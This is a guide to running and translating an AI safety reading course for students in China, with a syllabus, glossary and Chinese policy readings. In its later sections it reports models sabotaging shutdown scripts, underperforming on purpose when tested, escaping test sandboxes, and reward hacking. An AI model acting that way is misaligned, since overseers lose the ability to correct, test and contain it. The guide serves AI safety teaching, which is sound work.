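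No published study compares what students learn from the four. For a first course with mostly technical undergraduates, BlueDot's syllabus is the safest base because its permissions are explicit and its units are short. The Center's book is a better choice for a class with many law or philosophy students, if they can read long texts in English. BlueDot also has a 25-hour course, AGI Strategy, for people of any background.

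### Discussion, lectures, papers or exercises

A discussion cohort needs a facilitator who knows the week's text well, but the facilitator doesn't have to be a researcher. Participants can discuss the texts in Chinese, but they need enough English to read any that haven't been translated. An introductory cohort needs little machine learning beyond an explanation of how developers train a model.

Lectures demand the least of participants. One speaker can address 20 or 200 people in Chinese and adjust the technical level to the audience. But an organiser must find a new expert for each subject and will learn little about what the audience understood. Lectures make most sense as an opening event or as an introduction to one difficult week.

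A paper club is much more demanding for its members. They need technical vocabulary, usually in English, to read research papers, and at least one of them must be able to tell a strong result from a weak one. The Cambridge group lost its beginners for this reason. For graduate students who already read machine-learning papers, a club is easy to run, and members can take turns leading. A beginners' course can prepare people to join one.

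Practical exercises, such as testing a small model or training a probe (a simple classifier that looks for information inside a network), require students to know Python and some machine learning. They also require a helper who can fix code during the session and computers that can run the software. They involve less argument in English than essays do, although documentation and error messages are often in English. An older course, the Center for AI Safety's *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, required a background in deep learning. An organiser who recruits first-year students can limit exercises to comparing a chatbot's answers, which requires no code.

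### Reading during the meeting

MAIA and several other American student groups assign no work outside their meetings. At Brown University, BAIST (2026) planned about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion for each session of its policy programme. AI Safety UCI (2026), at the University of California, Irvine, mixed reading and discussion in sessions of one and a half to two hours and provided dinner.

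When participants read the text during the session, everyone has it fresh in mind and nobody needs to pretend to have read it. Facilitators can also see where people slow down. For Chinese undergraduates with heavy timetables, a course that takes two hours a week is easier to finish than one that takes five.

Groups that read during meetings cover less material. Eight weekly meetings with an hour of reading each give eight hours, whereas two and a half hours a week at home would give 20. People also read at different speeds, and the gap is probably wider in a second language. A student who reads English at 120 words a minute gets through about 5,400 words in 45 minutes, so a 4,000-word text leaves some time for rereading. A fluent reader would finish much sooner, so facilitators can give early finishers a harder question to answer in writing. Printed copies also help because students can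 put away their phones and laptops.

A compromise is to read the main text together and assign an hour of supporting homework. Students who skip it can still take part, and keen students have more to do.

### A plan for 24 undergraduates

Suppose a club has places for 24 undergraduates, mostly in computer science or engineering, and wants three cohorts of eight. The plan below uses BlueDot's course as its base. The hours are estimates because nobody has published a trial of this plan in China.

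Organisers first sort applicants by when they are free. If the timetable allows, they put students who have taken a machine-learning class in one cohort and beginners in the other two. Each cohort meets for two hours a week.

The schedule expands BlueDot Impact's six units to eight weeks. Week 1 covers the background that BlueDot expects, and the unit on training takes up weeks 3 and 4 because it is the longest. The timings BlueDot listed for that unit in May 2026 add up to 3 hours 25 minutes, more than the two to three hours a week that BlueDot advertises.

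| Week | Topic | Main text, read together | One hour at home beforehand | BlueDot unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How language models learn | Short account of training and fine-tuning | Introductory video or article | Preparation |
| 2 | Why alignment is difficult | Case of an AI agent exploiting its score | Find another measure that people or machines exploit | 1 |
| 3 | Training on human preferences | How human feedback changes a model | Compare two chatbot answers and explain a preference | 2, first half |
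| 4 | Limits of that training | Supervising work that people cannot check | Article on one proposed solution | 2, second half |
| 5 | Evaluations | What tests for dangerous abilities measure | One company's safety testing; students choose different companies | 3 |
| 6 | Interpretability | Introduction without equations | Write down what would count as evidence of deception | 4 |
| 7 | Control and misuse | How developers combine safeguards | Choose one safeguard and list ways it could fail | 5 |
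| 8 | Presentations | None | One-page project plan or critique | 6 |

A normal meeting starts with ten minutes on the homework, followed by 45 minutes of silent reading. Students then spend five minutes writing an answer to one question and 15 minutes comparing answers in pairs. The whole cohort has 35 minutes for discussion, and the last ten minutes are for open questions and next week's task. In week 8, each student has ten minutes to present and take questions, and the cohort uses the remaining 40 minutes for feedback and next steps.

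Each student commits 24 hours, 16 in meetings and eight at home. This is less than BlueDot's 30, so organisers must cut the reading. Units 2 to 5 are timed at 11 hours 20 minutes if a participant studies one company's tests, but the plan allows 8 hours 45 minutes for them in weeks 3 to 7, including the homework exercises. Students working in English will be slower than the timings assume, so about half of BlueDot's list is realistic.

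Each of the three facilitators needs about 36 hours. Four are for training before the course, which could use BlueDot's free materials. The other 32 are spread over the course at four hours a week: two in the meeting, one and a half preparing, and half an hour comparing notes with the other facilitators. A fourth person should coordinate and stand in when a facilitator is ill. ENAIS told local organisers to expect two to ten hours of work a week during recruitment, even though its central team handled the applications. A club that does everything itself might set aside 30 hours before the first meeting and two hours a week after it.

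If students finish at the 54 per cent rate ENAIS gave for recent rounds, 13 of the 24 will remain, or about four in each cohort. Organisers should therefore ask for a second possible meeting time on the application form so that they can merge two cohorts halfway through.

### Signs of a poor choice

Unread texts are the easiest problem to detect. At the start of a meeting, the facilitator can ask everyone to write one sentence stating the home reading's main claim. If three of eight students can't do this two weeks running, the readings are too long, too difficult or badly timed. Reminders rarely fix these problems, but the organiser can halve the reading or have students read it during the meeting.

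It can be hard for a facilitator to notice that a discussion has turned into a lecture, but a colleague can sit in and record who speaks. If the facilitator talks for more than about a third of the discussion, or students address every remark to the facilitator, something is wrong. The facilitator may simply like explaining, or students may be asking for explanations because the text assumes knowledge of machine learning they don't have. In the second case, a ten-minute introduction at the start will help more than telling the facilitator to talk less.

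Students who seem shy may be struggling with the language. If they speak freely in pairs but fall silent in the group, or spend the discussion working out what sentences mean, they may need a Chinese text or permission to answer in Chinese. If the same two people answer every technical question, the range of levels in the cohort is probably too wide. Easy agreement in every meeting suggests that the readings present only one side. AI Safety USC, a student group in Los Angeles, wants participants to form their own views instead of deferring to others, and sometimes changes its readings during the course to suit the discussion.

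Organisers can catch most of these problems by week 3 with an anonymous form that asks how long the reading took, which part was unclear and whether the student spoke. Replies from students who have missed a meeting matter most, so the coordinator should message them individually.

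## Translating the readings into Chinese

Students who argue well in Chinese but struggle with an English text may need a translation. None of the four base curricula has a confirmed official Chinese version, so an organiser has to decide how much of the course to translate, if any.

### Arguments for translating and for waiting

In August 2022, jskatt asked on the EA Forum whether AGI Safety Fundamentals had a Mandarin equivalent. Someone replied that a translation project had won an ideas competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. But that project covered general texts on effective altruism, and one participant thought alignment course material was a much higher priority.

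The participant argued that a translated course would let readers skip most of the steps that general material requires. Someone who starts from general material must go from wanting to do good, to liking effective altruism, to thinking alignment is important, to wanting to work on it. Mandarin speakers who got that far would then find very few structured ways to learn. With a translated course, a student would only have to see why AI might be extremely dangerous and why advanced systems might come soon. The weak point is the premise that few Chinese students can use the English course. jskatt believed this, but nobody in the thread had data on it.

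Four years earlier, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had argued for patience in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018). He argued that first impressions are hard to undo, so a bad early translation can harm years of later work. He added that good translation is difficult and that English texts are often out of date. He also argued that mass publicity oversimplifies complicated ideas, and that a few people committed to those ideas achieve more than hundreds who have only heard of them.

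Todd illustrated the difficulty with Chinese examples. The first translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differed by one character from 生化危机, the title of a computer game. Todd wanted organisers to start with small-group conversations, draft written materials once they had a community of around 100 people, and publish only after testing.

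The first person to reply to Todd objected that most of this was a case against mass publicity. Leaders of small groups wanted texts in their own language to share with members, and otherwise had to struggle through English or do without. Todd answered that in practice people who translate things also publish them widely. A Chinese reader living in the West agreed with starting small but thought a core set of professionally translated texts would help ideas stick. The same reader acknowledged, though, that the first members would probably be elite students and urban professionals, who could read English anyway.

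Experience elsewhere was mixed. Someone involved in the German-language movement said that translations of two introductory books had left a lasting impression that effective altruism was mainly about donating, while more advanced texts stayed in English. A Czech organiser thought delay also had a downside, because capable volunteers lose interest. Todd later became more favourable to expansion if a capable native-speaking team led it, and gave the "Tianxia Fellowship in China" as a good example. His comment is evidence that Tianxia ran a programme under that name, but it doesn't show what participants studied.

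Only some of Todd's reasons apply to technical course texts. A facilitator can correct a cohort's first impression the following week, but vocabulary is harder to change because students reuse the first Chinese term they learn in their own slides and, later, with their own cohorts. Topics such as interpretability, where Chinese researchers already have a standard word, are easier to translate than an essay about catastrophe. The objection to mass publicity hardly applies to a handout for eight people, but it does apply if the organiser posts the handout on a public WeChat account. Outdated sources are a bigger problem here than they were for Todd because BlueDot revises its course often.

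The choice therefore depends mainly on who applies. An organiser can give applicants a 600-word extract from the first reading and ask them to state its main claim in Chinese. If most can do this within ten minutes, a glossary and a one-page Chinese summary for each week should be enough. If many can't, the main texts need translating. Groups outside the elite campuses probably need translations more often, but no published test of Chinese applicants confirms this.

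### Chinese versions that already exist

Several books already have Chinese translations. gpcn's *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* gives the Chinese titles of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (AI新生) and Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (危崖). The 2022 thread also mentions Mandarin versions of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, about the future of AI, and of the Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah and others summarised new research.

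Chinese versions of some newer texts are online. A personal website has an annotated translation of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a research post arguing that training a model to explain why actions are right works better than only showing it correct behaviour. The Chinese financial outlet Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) published a nearly complete version of "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei's essay on the dangers of powerful AI.

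| Work | Translator | Chinese version | Completeness | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | Not confirmed | By 2021 | Book; not checked for cuts | Older than the 2023 English afterword |
| *The Precipice* | Not confirmed | By 2022 | Book; not checked for cuts | No revision confirmed |
| *Life 3.0* | Not confirmed | By 2022 | Not confirmed | No revision confirmed |
| Alignment Newsletter | Not confirmed | By 2022 | Number of issues not confirmed | English series apparently dormant |
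| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Not confirmed; Wall Street News published it | 2026 | At least one paragraph missing | Not confirmed |
| *Teaching Claude Why* | Owner of a personal website | 2026 | Not confirmed | Gives the date of the original |

For the books, the copyright page of a printed copy will supply most of the missing details. Searching for *Human Compatible* by its Chinese title can turn up the Japanese edition, which is also called AI新生. *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists Nobuhiko Matsui as the Japanese edition's translator and Misuzu Shobo in Tokyo as its publisher.

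The 2022 thread also lists "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" among the works available in Mandarin, though this paper may have been written in Chinese first. Its title closely matches that of an article by the Chinese scientists Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues, which a Concordia analyst described in jskatt's thread. The scientists summarised possible approaches to alignment, drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and recommended that China pay more attention to the subject. If it is the same article, organisers can use the Chinese original and don't need to translate it.

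The table omits the texts that Concordia translated for its lecture series, because their titles are unknown. Organisers looking for governance readings could search the *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development* from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The series is intended for exchange between cultures, so organisers should check which language each document was originally written in.

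Existing translations still need to be compared with the originals. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. Wall Street News left one paragraph out of Amodei's essay, the one singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Someone who reads only the Chinese can't see either change. Duff thought individual writers and editors had probably made these choices without state instruction.

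However, 85 per cent of the sources reported the essays neutrally, and Duff estimated that coverage of two of the essays had reached more than a million readers each. Some applicants will already know the broad arguments about superintelligence from WeChat or the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Translators may do more good by working on technical explanations that journalists have less reason to cover.

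### From permission to finished text

The organiser should get permission before translating, because a refusal would make the work useless. If the course provider doesn't own a linked reading, the request to its owner should say who will read the translation and whether it will be public, and ask whether the organiser may revise it later. The owner of a book may already have sold the Chinese rights. If nobody replies, the group can write its own summary in Chinese and link to the English text. Distributing a machine translation also requires permission.

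The next step is to settle the glossary so that volunteers translate terms such as "oversight" consistently. Each entry needs the English term, the chosen Chinese translation, a one-sentence definition and any translations to avoid. The translator should put the English in brackets when a term first appears so that students can search for more about it.

A language model can then produce the draft. It works best when given the glossary, an instruction to keep every sentence, and a few paragraphs at a time, numbered so that omissions are easy to find. Current models write fluent Chinese, which makes their mistakes harder to notice, so the translator should check every negation, number and word such as "may" or "must" against the English. The translator also needs to decide how to handle links, because a link to an essential definition doesn't help a Chinese reader if it leads to another English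 article.

After that, someone who knows alignment should review the text. In the discussion of his article, Todd doubted that professional translators could choose the right terms on their own and wanted them to work with someone who understood the ideas. For a technical reading, a graduate student in machine learning could do this. The reviewer reads the Chinese alone first, to see where a student would get lost, and then compares it with the English.

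Three students who haven't read the English version can then test the translation. The organiser asks each student to state the main claim, give an example and mark any sentence they had to read twice. If all three misunderstand the same sentence, the translation is at fault, even if the reviewer approved it.

The finished translation should begin with the original title, author, publication date and web address. It should also give the date the translator copied the source, the glossary version, and the names of the translator and reviewer if they agree to be named. The website with the Chinese version of *Teaching Claude Why* gives some of these details (the original title, author and date). A private copy of the English text, saved on the day the translator copied it, lets a later volunteer see exactly what has changed.

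### A working glossary

*亦正亦邪大模型* (2024) is a good source for the glossary. It introduces a special issue on the safety of large models in the Chinese journal 计算机研究与发展 (Journal of Computer Research and Development), and gives English equivalents for many of its terms. It has no Chinese terms for reward hacking, scalable oversight, deceptive alignment or loss of control, so the table gives versions in general use for those four. An organiser should check these against a recent Chinese paper before using them.

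| English | Suggested Chinese | Basis | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 对齐 | Journal | 价值观对齐 means alignment with values in particular |
| Interpretability | 可解释性 | Journal | Also translates "explainability" |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 目标错误泛化 | Journal | Needs an example for beginners |
| Reward misspecification | 奖励错误规范 | Journal | 规范 can also mean a rule or standard |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 基于人类反馈的强化学习 | Journal | Long; add RLHF |
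| Sycophancy | 讨好奉承 | Journal | 谄媚 is a shorter alternative |
| Red teaming | 红队测试 | Journal | Covers testing by people or by models |
| Constitutional AI | AI 宪法 | Journal | 宪法 is also a country's constitution |
| Reward hacking | 奖励黑客 | General use | 奖励作弊 ("reward cheating") competes |
| Scalable oversight | 可扩展监督 | General use | 监督 also appears in "supervised learning" |
| Deceptive alignment | 欺骗性对齐 | General use | The model deceives, not the developer |
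| Loss of control | 失控 | General use | Also describes an ordinary malfunction |

对齐 is the standard translation of "alignment", but some writers use it more broadly than others. The journal's editors describe safety alignment (安全对齐) as guiding a model towards harmlessness during fine-tuning and removing harmful or false output. Some Chinese academics also question the term itself, so a facilitator shouldn't present it as undisputed. *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, a post by a Chinese practitioner, discusses one professor's critical reflections on the term.

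"Reward hacking" is the hardest term to translate. In 奖励黑客, the second word means a computer hacker, which suggests that an outsider broke into the reward system. 奖励作弊 ("reward cheating") is easier for beginners but implies that the model knows it is cheating. Neither implication fits the boat in the CoastRunners game. A course can use 奖励黑客, because students will see it elsewhere, and explain that it means a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

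The "oversight" in "scalable oversight" can be translated as 监督 or 监管, but readers may misunderstand either word. Engineers know 监督 from 监督微调 (supervised fine-tuning), in which a model learns from example answers. 监管 usually means regulation by an authority, which would mislead law students. A short definition in the text prevents both misreadings.

"Deceptive alignment" means that a model appears aligned during training while pursuing a different goal. Students of network security may know 欺骗 ("deception") from 欺骗防御 ("deception defence"), in which defenders try to mislead attackers, so it helps to say who is deceiving whom. 失控 is natural Chinese for "loss of control", but it also describes a skidding car. 人类失去对AI系统的控制 ("humans lose control of an AI system") is clumsier but unambiguous.

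### One passage corrected

The following passage was written as an exercise and resembles explanations in introductory courses. The draft reads smoothly but contains three serious errors.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| English | The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If training optimises against it too hard, the policy may learn to exploit its errors. A high reward is then no evidence that the system is aligned. |
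| Misleading draft | 奖励模型只是人类意愿的代理。如果训练过度针对它进行优化，政策就可能学会利用它的误差。这时，高奖励说明系统没有对齐。 |
| Corrected | 奖励模型只是一个近似指标，用来代表人们真正想要的结果。如果训练过度追求这个指标，策略（policy，即正在训练的模型）就可能学会利用奖励模型的误差。这时，即使奖励很高，也不能说明系统已经对齐。 |

The draft translates "proxy" as 代理, but Chinese writers also use that word for an AI agent, so a beginner could think that the reward model acts on people's behalf. The correction calls the reward model an approximate measure. The draft also translates "policy" as 政策, which means a government policy. The reinforcement learning term is 策略.

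The last error is the worst because no glossary would catch it. The English sentence means that a high reward does not show that the system is aligned, but the draft means that a high reward shows that the system is not aligned. That claim is much stronger, and it is false because a well-aligned system can also score highly. Asking a student to explain the sentence would reveal the mistake at once.

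### Hours for one week's readings

No Chinese group has published its translation costs, so these figures are estimates. They are based on a main text of 4,000 English words and a home reading of 2,000, both non-mathematical, and on a translator and reviewer who read English well. Together the texts would be roughly 10,000 Chinese characters long.

| Task | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Request permission | 1 |
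| Add the week's terms to the glossary | 1 |
| Produce and lay out a machine draft | 1 |
| Revise it at 1,000 English words an hour | 6 |
| Specialist review at 1,500 English words an hour | 4 |
| One-hour test with three students and an organiser | 4 |
| Make final corrections and record the source | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

If the revision and review take twice as long, which is plausible for a research paper, the total rises to 29 hours. Without a machine draft, a translator working at 300 words an hour would need 20 hours instead of seven to produce and revise the Chinese.

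The eight-week plan for 24 undergraduates has readings in seven of the weeks. Translating all of them would take about 133 hours, plus perhaps four to set up the glossary. That is more than the 108 hours the three facilitators together spend on the whole course. Few clubs can spare that much time for a first cohort. Leaving the home readings in English saves only a little over three hours a week, because permissions and testing still take time.

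A smaller first round would include the glossary, a one-page summary for every week and full translations of two weeks' readings, preferably those on why alignment is difficult and on the limits of human feedback. If each of the seven summaries takes three hours, the whole round would take about 63 hours. The organisers can then compare attendance and comprehension in the translated weeks with the other weeks before translating more.

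### When the source changes

A translation can become outdated when the original is revised. Russell's publisher reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain in September 2023 with a new afterword, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023). The Chinese edition came out in 2021 or earlier, so it has Russell's original argument but can't include the afterword, which he wrote after the release of ChatGPT.

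The Chinese version of the Alignment Newsletter could match the English and still leave out four years of research. A commenter in the 2022 thread said the two were in sync, but the latest episode of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio edition, dates from July 2022. Lists of resources disappear too. In January 2023, Vael Gates retired a post that listed several of the Mandarin translations, and sent readers to another site, according to a summary of Gates (2023), *Resources I send to AI researchers about AI safety*.

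Online courses change more often and with less notice. A provider may replace an article, move a topic to another week or rewrite an exercise that refers to a text the Chinese group has already translated. The Chinese syllabus is then out of date, and its participants read English discussion questions about an article they haven't seen. The group should keep one version for the whole cohort, because translating the latest unit halfway through a term would mix two versions.

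About a month before the next cohort, a volunteer can compare the saved English copy with the current page. Spelling corrections can wait, but if a claim or definition has changed, the group will need to retranslate that paragraph and check it with the specialist. If an article has been replaced, the group will need to translate the new one from scratch. If the provider replaces the readings for two of seven weeks, the group will have about 38 hours of new work.

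It makes sense to translate first the texts that will stay accurate longest. An explanation of why a score can be a poor substitute for a goal may last for years. An account of how companies test their latest models may be out of date within months, so writing a Chinese summary with a date on it is a better use of volunteers' time than translating the full text. If nobody can check the translations before the next cohort, the organiser should at least tell participants when they were last checked.

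## Adapting the content for students in China

Students in China could understand a faithfully translated course and still find little they can use, because it keeps the parts written for students in Britain or the United States. An exercise may require ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in mainland China. A policy unit may compare US and EU rules, and the last week may point graduates towards employers in London and San Francisco.

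Assumptions from effective altruism are harder to notice. Writers in that movement often assume that readers choose a career by asking where they can do the most good, and that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today. A discussion question such as "How much of your career should go to this problem?" depends on those views. An organiser can drop that question without weakening the technical argument, because explaining why an AI agent exploits the way it is scored doesn't require them.

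Whether an example can be replaced depends on its purpose. If students use ChatGPT to see a model state something false with confidence, any chatbot they can open will do. If a reading on the European Union's AI Act is meant to show how regulators sort systems by danger, a Chinese document that grades AI risks can take its place, but a course about international negotiations should keep the reading on the Act.

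### What Chinese courses have changed

No Chinese organiser appears to have published an adapted syllabus alongside the English original, and none of the Chinese programmes on record is known to have started from one of the base curricula. So nobody is known to have tested the changes proposed below on a Chinese cohort.

### The charge of repeating Western ideas

In late April 2023, a user in China who writes as Lao Mein posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* on the discussion site LessWrong. Lao Mein had looked through Chinese forums on AI safety, effective altruism and rationality, and thought most members were expatriates or people living abroad. Most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western concepts. According to Lao Mein, Concordia was the only significant AI safety group and worked only on field-building, while the one group doing technical alignment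 research relied on its founder's own money.

Lao Mein blamed a shortage of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. Lao Mein also thought appeals to altruism would fail because many Chinese people considered it naive to want to change the world. Lao Mein preferred to pay people, and guessed that ten graduates doing technical alignment in Shanghai would build the field faster than ten expatriates hired to promote it in Beijing.

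The post is best read as one person's impression of a few circles in spring 2023. One reader complained that it had almost no evidence and no links. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good. This reader's interview on AI safety with the magazine 三联生活周刊 (Sanlian Lifeweek) drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat. When someone asked for links to the forums, Lao Mein replied that Tianxia's were invitation-only and mostly for expatriates, and admitted needing to look harder for discussions among Chinese people.

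Later evidence counts against the claim that China had no AI safety field. Concordia's 2024 survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models) in the six months before publication, up from six a month in the seven months before that. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at the French AI summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Concordia has an interest in showing that the field is growing, but anyone can check the papers.

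None of this shows what students were reading. A laboratory can publish excellent alignment research while a nearby reading group discusses translated blog posts, and nobody has published a survey of such groups. Western influence is also a poor test of quality. Concordia sorted the Chinese papers into categories partly taken from Dan Hendrycks's work. A 2025 Chinese report on AI safety cites a German study of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and Stanford's AI Index, according to ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations. Chinese students need some of the same ideas as everyone else, with examples and reasons that make sense to them.

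The replies about motives are anecdotal and don't agree. Lao Mein's colleagues found AI risk interesting and would have considered working on it for good pay. One commenter thought appeals to the public good could work, and quoted a well-known saying about worrying before the rest of the world does (先天下之忧而忧). Another suggested rewriting the arguments as Communist Party slogans, which Lao Mein strongly advised against. An organiser can avoid guessing applicants' motives by opening with an engineering problem and asking them why they want to join.

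### Chinese alignment research as core reading

Chinese papers can replace some English readings on how developers train and test models. In 2023, researchers led by Shanghai AI Lab published FLAMES, a test of Chinese-language models that covers fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality. Its morality category includes harmony, benevolence and courtesy. Concordia AI reported that Claude scored highest of the 12 models tested, with only 63 per cent. In the week on human preferences, students could debate whether a courteous answer deserves a higher score than a blunt but more helpful one. They can draw on their own experience, and the debate leads to the harder question of whose preferences the training should follow.

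The week on the limits of human feedback could include work by Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University on weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model improves the answers of a stronger one. The week on evaluations could use OpenEval, a set of tests from Tianjin University that covers power-seeking and self-awareness as well as ordinary harms. A cohort that wants a longer text could read a section of "AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls". Peking University led the paper and two Concordia AI staff members contributed to it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

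Interpretability is harder to cover with Chinese papers. *The State of AI Safety in China* found relatively little Chinese work on interpreting frontier models, so the English introduction should probably stay. Chinese papers don't solve the language problem either, because Chinese machine-learning researchers publish mostly in English and write for specialists. A facilitator can assign a paper's abstract and one chart, with a one-page summary in Chinese. The boat in the CoastRunners game is still a better first example than a research paper, whether Chinese or foreign.

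### Two frameworks to read in class

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It explains how developers can identify severe risks, set limits, test models against those limits and choose safeguards. A "red line" marks a level of risk that developers should not accept, and a "yellow line" gives early warning. The framework treats loss of control as its own category of risk, alongside misuse, accidents and risks to society as a whole.

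This framework fits the week on evaluations, when each student studies one developer's safety testing. One student can present the framework and another an American company's policy. The group can then compare who sets the limits, who checks the results and what happens when a model exceeds a limit. The comparison works because both documents address developers, whereas a national law or a set of ethical principles would cover different questions.

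The government-backed text is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework isn't binding, but in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng expected regulators to use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

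The framework is practical for a bilingual course because the Chinese text fills the first 48 pages and an English version the next 80 or so. Nobody has to translate it, and students can compare the terms. It is far too long to assign whole, but the fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, makes a good extract together with a short box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour". The framework describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

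Students should also learn that the framework covers much more than the course's definition of AI safety. TC260 counts foreign export controls on chips and software among the inherent security risks of AI. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, lists ideological security and "cognitive warfare" among the topics missing from American documents. It argues that Chinese officials worry about technology escaping the order of the state and society, while Americans worry about it escaping humans. That contrast is oversimplified, since the same framework has a principle on keeping AI under human control, but it makes a good discussion question.

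TC260 has revised the framework every year since 2024, so organisers should check for a new version before each cohort. Material on version 2.0 is still useful as background. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained who drafted that version and suggested it might preview future technical standards.

### Exercises on Chinese open-weight models

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so a Chinese course doesn't need to build its exercises around American chatbots. Beginners can use a web version, while a technical cohort can run a small model on its own computer and examine its internals. The interpretability week would then have an exercise using a Chinese model, even if its reading stays in English.

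In one exercise that needs no code, each pair of students writes five questions about everyday safety, such as whether a chatbot should reveal a classmate's address. They ask a chatbot each question twice, as multiple choice and as an open question. This is a small version of the 2023 study by Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, which measured how consistently 14 models answered the two forms. Newer models may show no gap, which students should report too. Students will see how the form of a test can affect its result, though five questions can't establish that a model is safe.

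Students can also ask a model the same question in Chinese and English. Bilingual students can judge differences in tone that an automatic score would miss. Researchers at Tianjin University have studied whether developers can control value alignment across languages.

Discussing published test results is a safer way to teach students about misuse than asking them to produce attack code. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tested 15 open-source coding models from three companies. According to Concordia AI's summary, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm with no changes. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Students can discuss what the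 32.7 per cent is a share of, what they would need to know about the requests, and whether "medium" is a fair description.

### How Chinese documents rank loss of control

Chinese officials are paying more attention to loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that, under the 2024 framework, a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control could not be ruled out. The framework gained a principle on preventing loss of control in 2025, and by 2026 official descriptions covered behaviour that models had already shown in tests. In May 2026, regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk in guidelines for AI agents, and in July President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control.

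DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of that speech, calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The contributor adds that neither the speech nor other policy signals clearly show that Chinese leaders share the international AI safety community's concerns about alignment. Officials may worry mainly about unreliable agents that damage systems. Others are more hopeful. In July 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group known for its pessimism about AI, published the paper *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*.

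In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they were and how mature the technology was. It rated loss of control of artificial general intelligence "medium-low priority" because, although the harm would be very high, the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology were both low. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium priority, because they are likely and involve mature technology, although they do less harm. CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, as Concordia AI notes.

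A facilitator can make the disagreement clearer with simple numbers. Suppose loss of control would be 1,000 times as harmful as a data leak and one-hundredth as likely. Its expected harm would then be ten times as large, which would reverse CAICT's order. But nobody knows the real figures, and a regulator with limited staff has reason to start with harms that are already happening. Technical standards are also hard to write for systems nobody has built. Someone who would put loss of control first can reply that preparation takes years, and that people could not learn from a permanent loss of control and try again.

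CAICT published its ranking before OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and before the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a British government testing sandbox in August. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an explainer in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, warns against reading too much into the July case. It cites the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which concluded that existing systems lacked the full set of abilities needed for a complete loss of control. A student might therefore rate an agent escaping a test as more likely than CAICT did, but leave permanent loss of control at "low".

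The disagreement also exists within China, so a facilitator shouldn't present it as China against the West. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council to have legal power to suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. A World Internet Conference report, co-led by the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, refers to risks to human survival. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently.

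In a cohort of eight, four students can defend CAICT's ranking while the other four argue for high priority, with the groups swapping sides after ten minutes. If the facilitator assigns sides at random, nobody has to declare a personal opinion of a state-affiliated report. Each side should name one piece of evidence that would change its rating. Students defending the ranking might name an agent that resisted repeated attempts to shut it down outside a test, while those arguing for high priority might name several years in which agents became more capable and remained easy to correct.

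### One week reworked

The original week below combines texts often used in English-language courses rather than reproducing any one syllabus. Ajeya Cotra's "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021) compares training a powerful model to a child choosing an adult to run a company, when some candidates only pretend to care about the child's interests. Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) describes a gradual loss of control as people hand decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets. The week also includes a policy brief on the United States or Europe and a 2025 report by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, on models that sabotaged a shutdown script.

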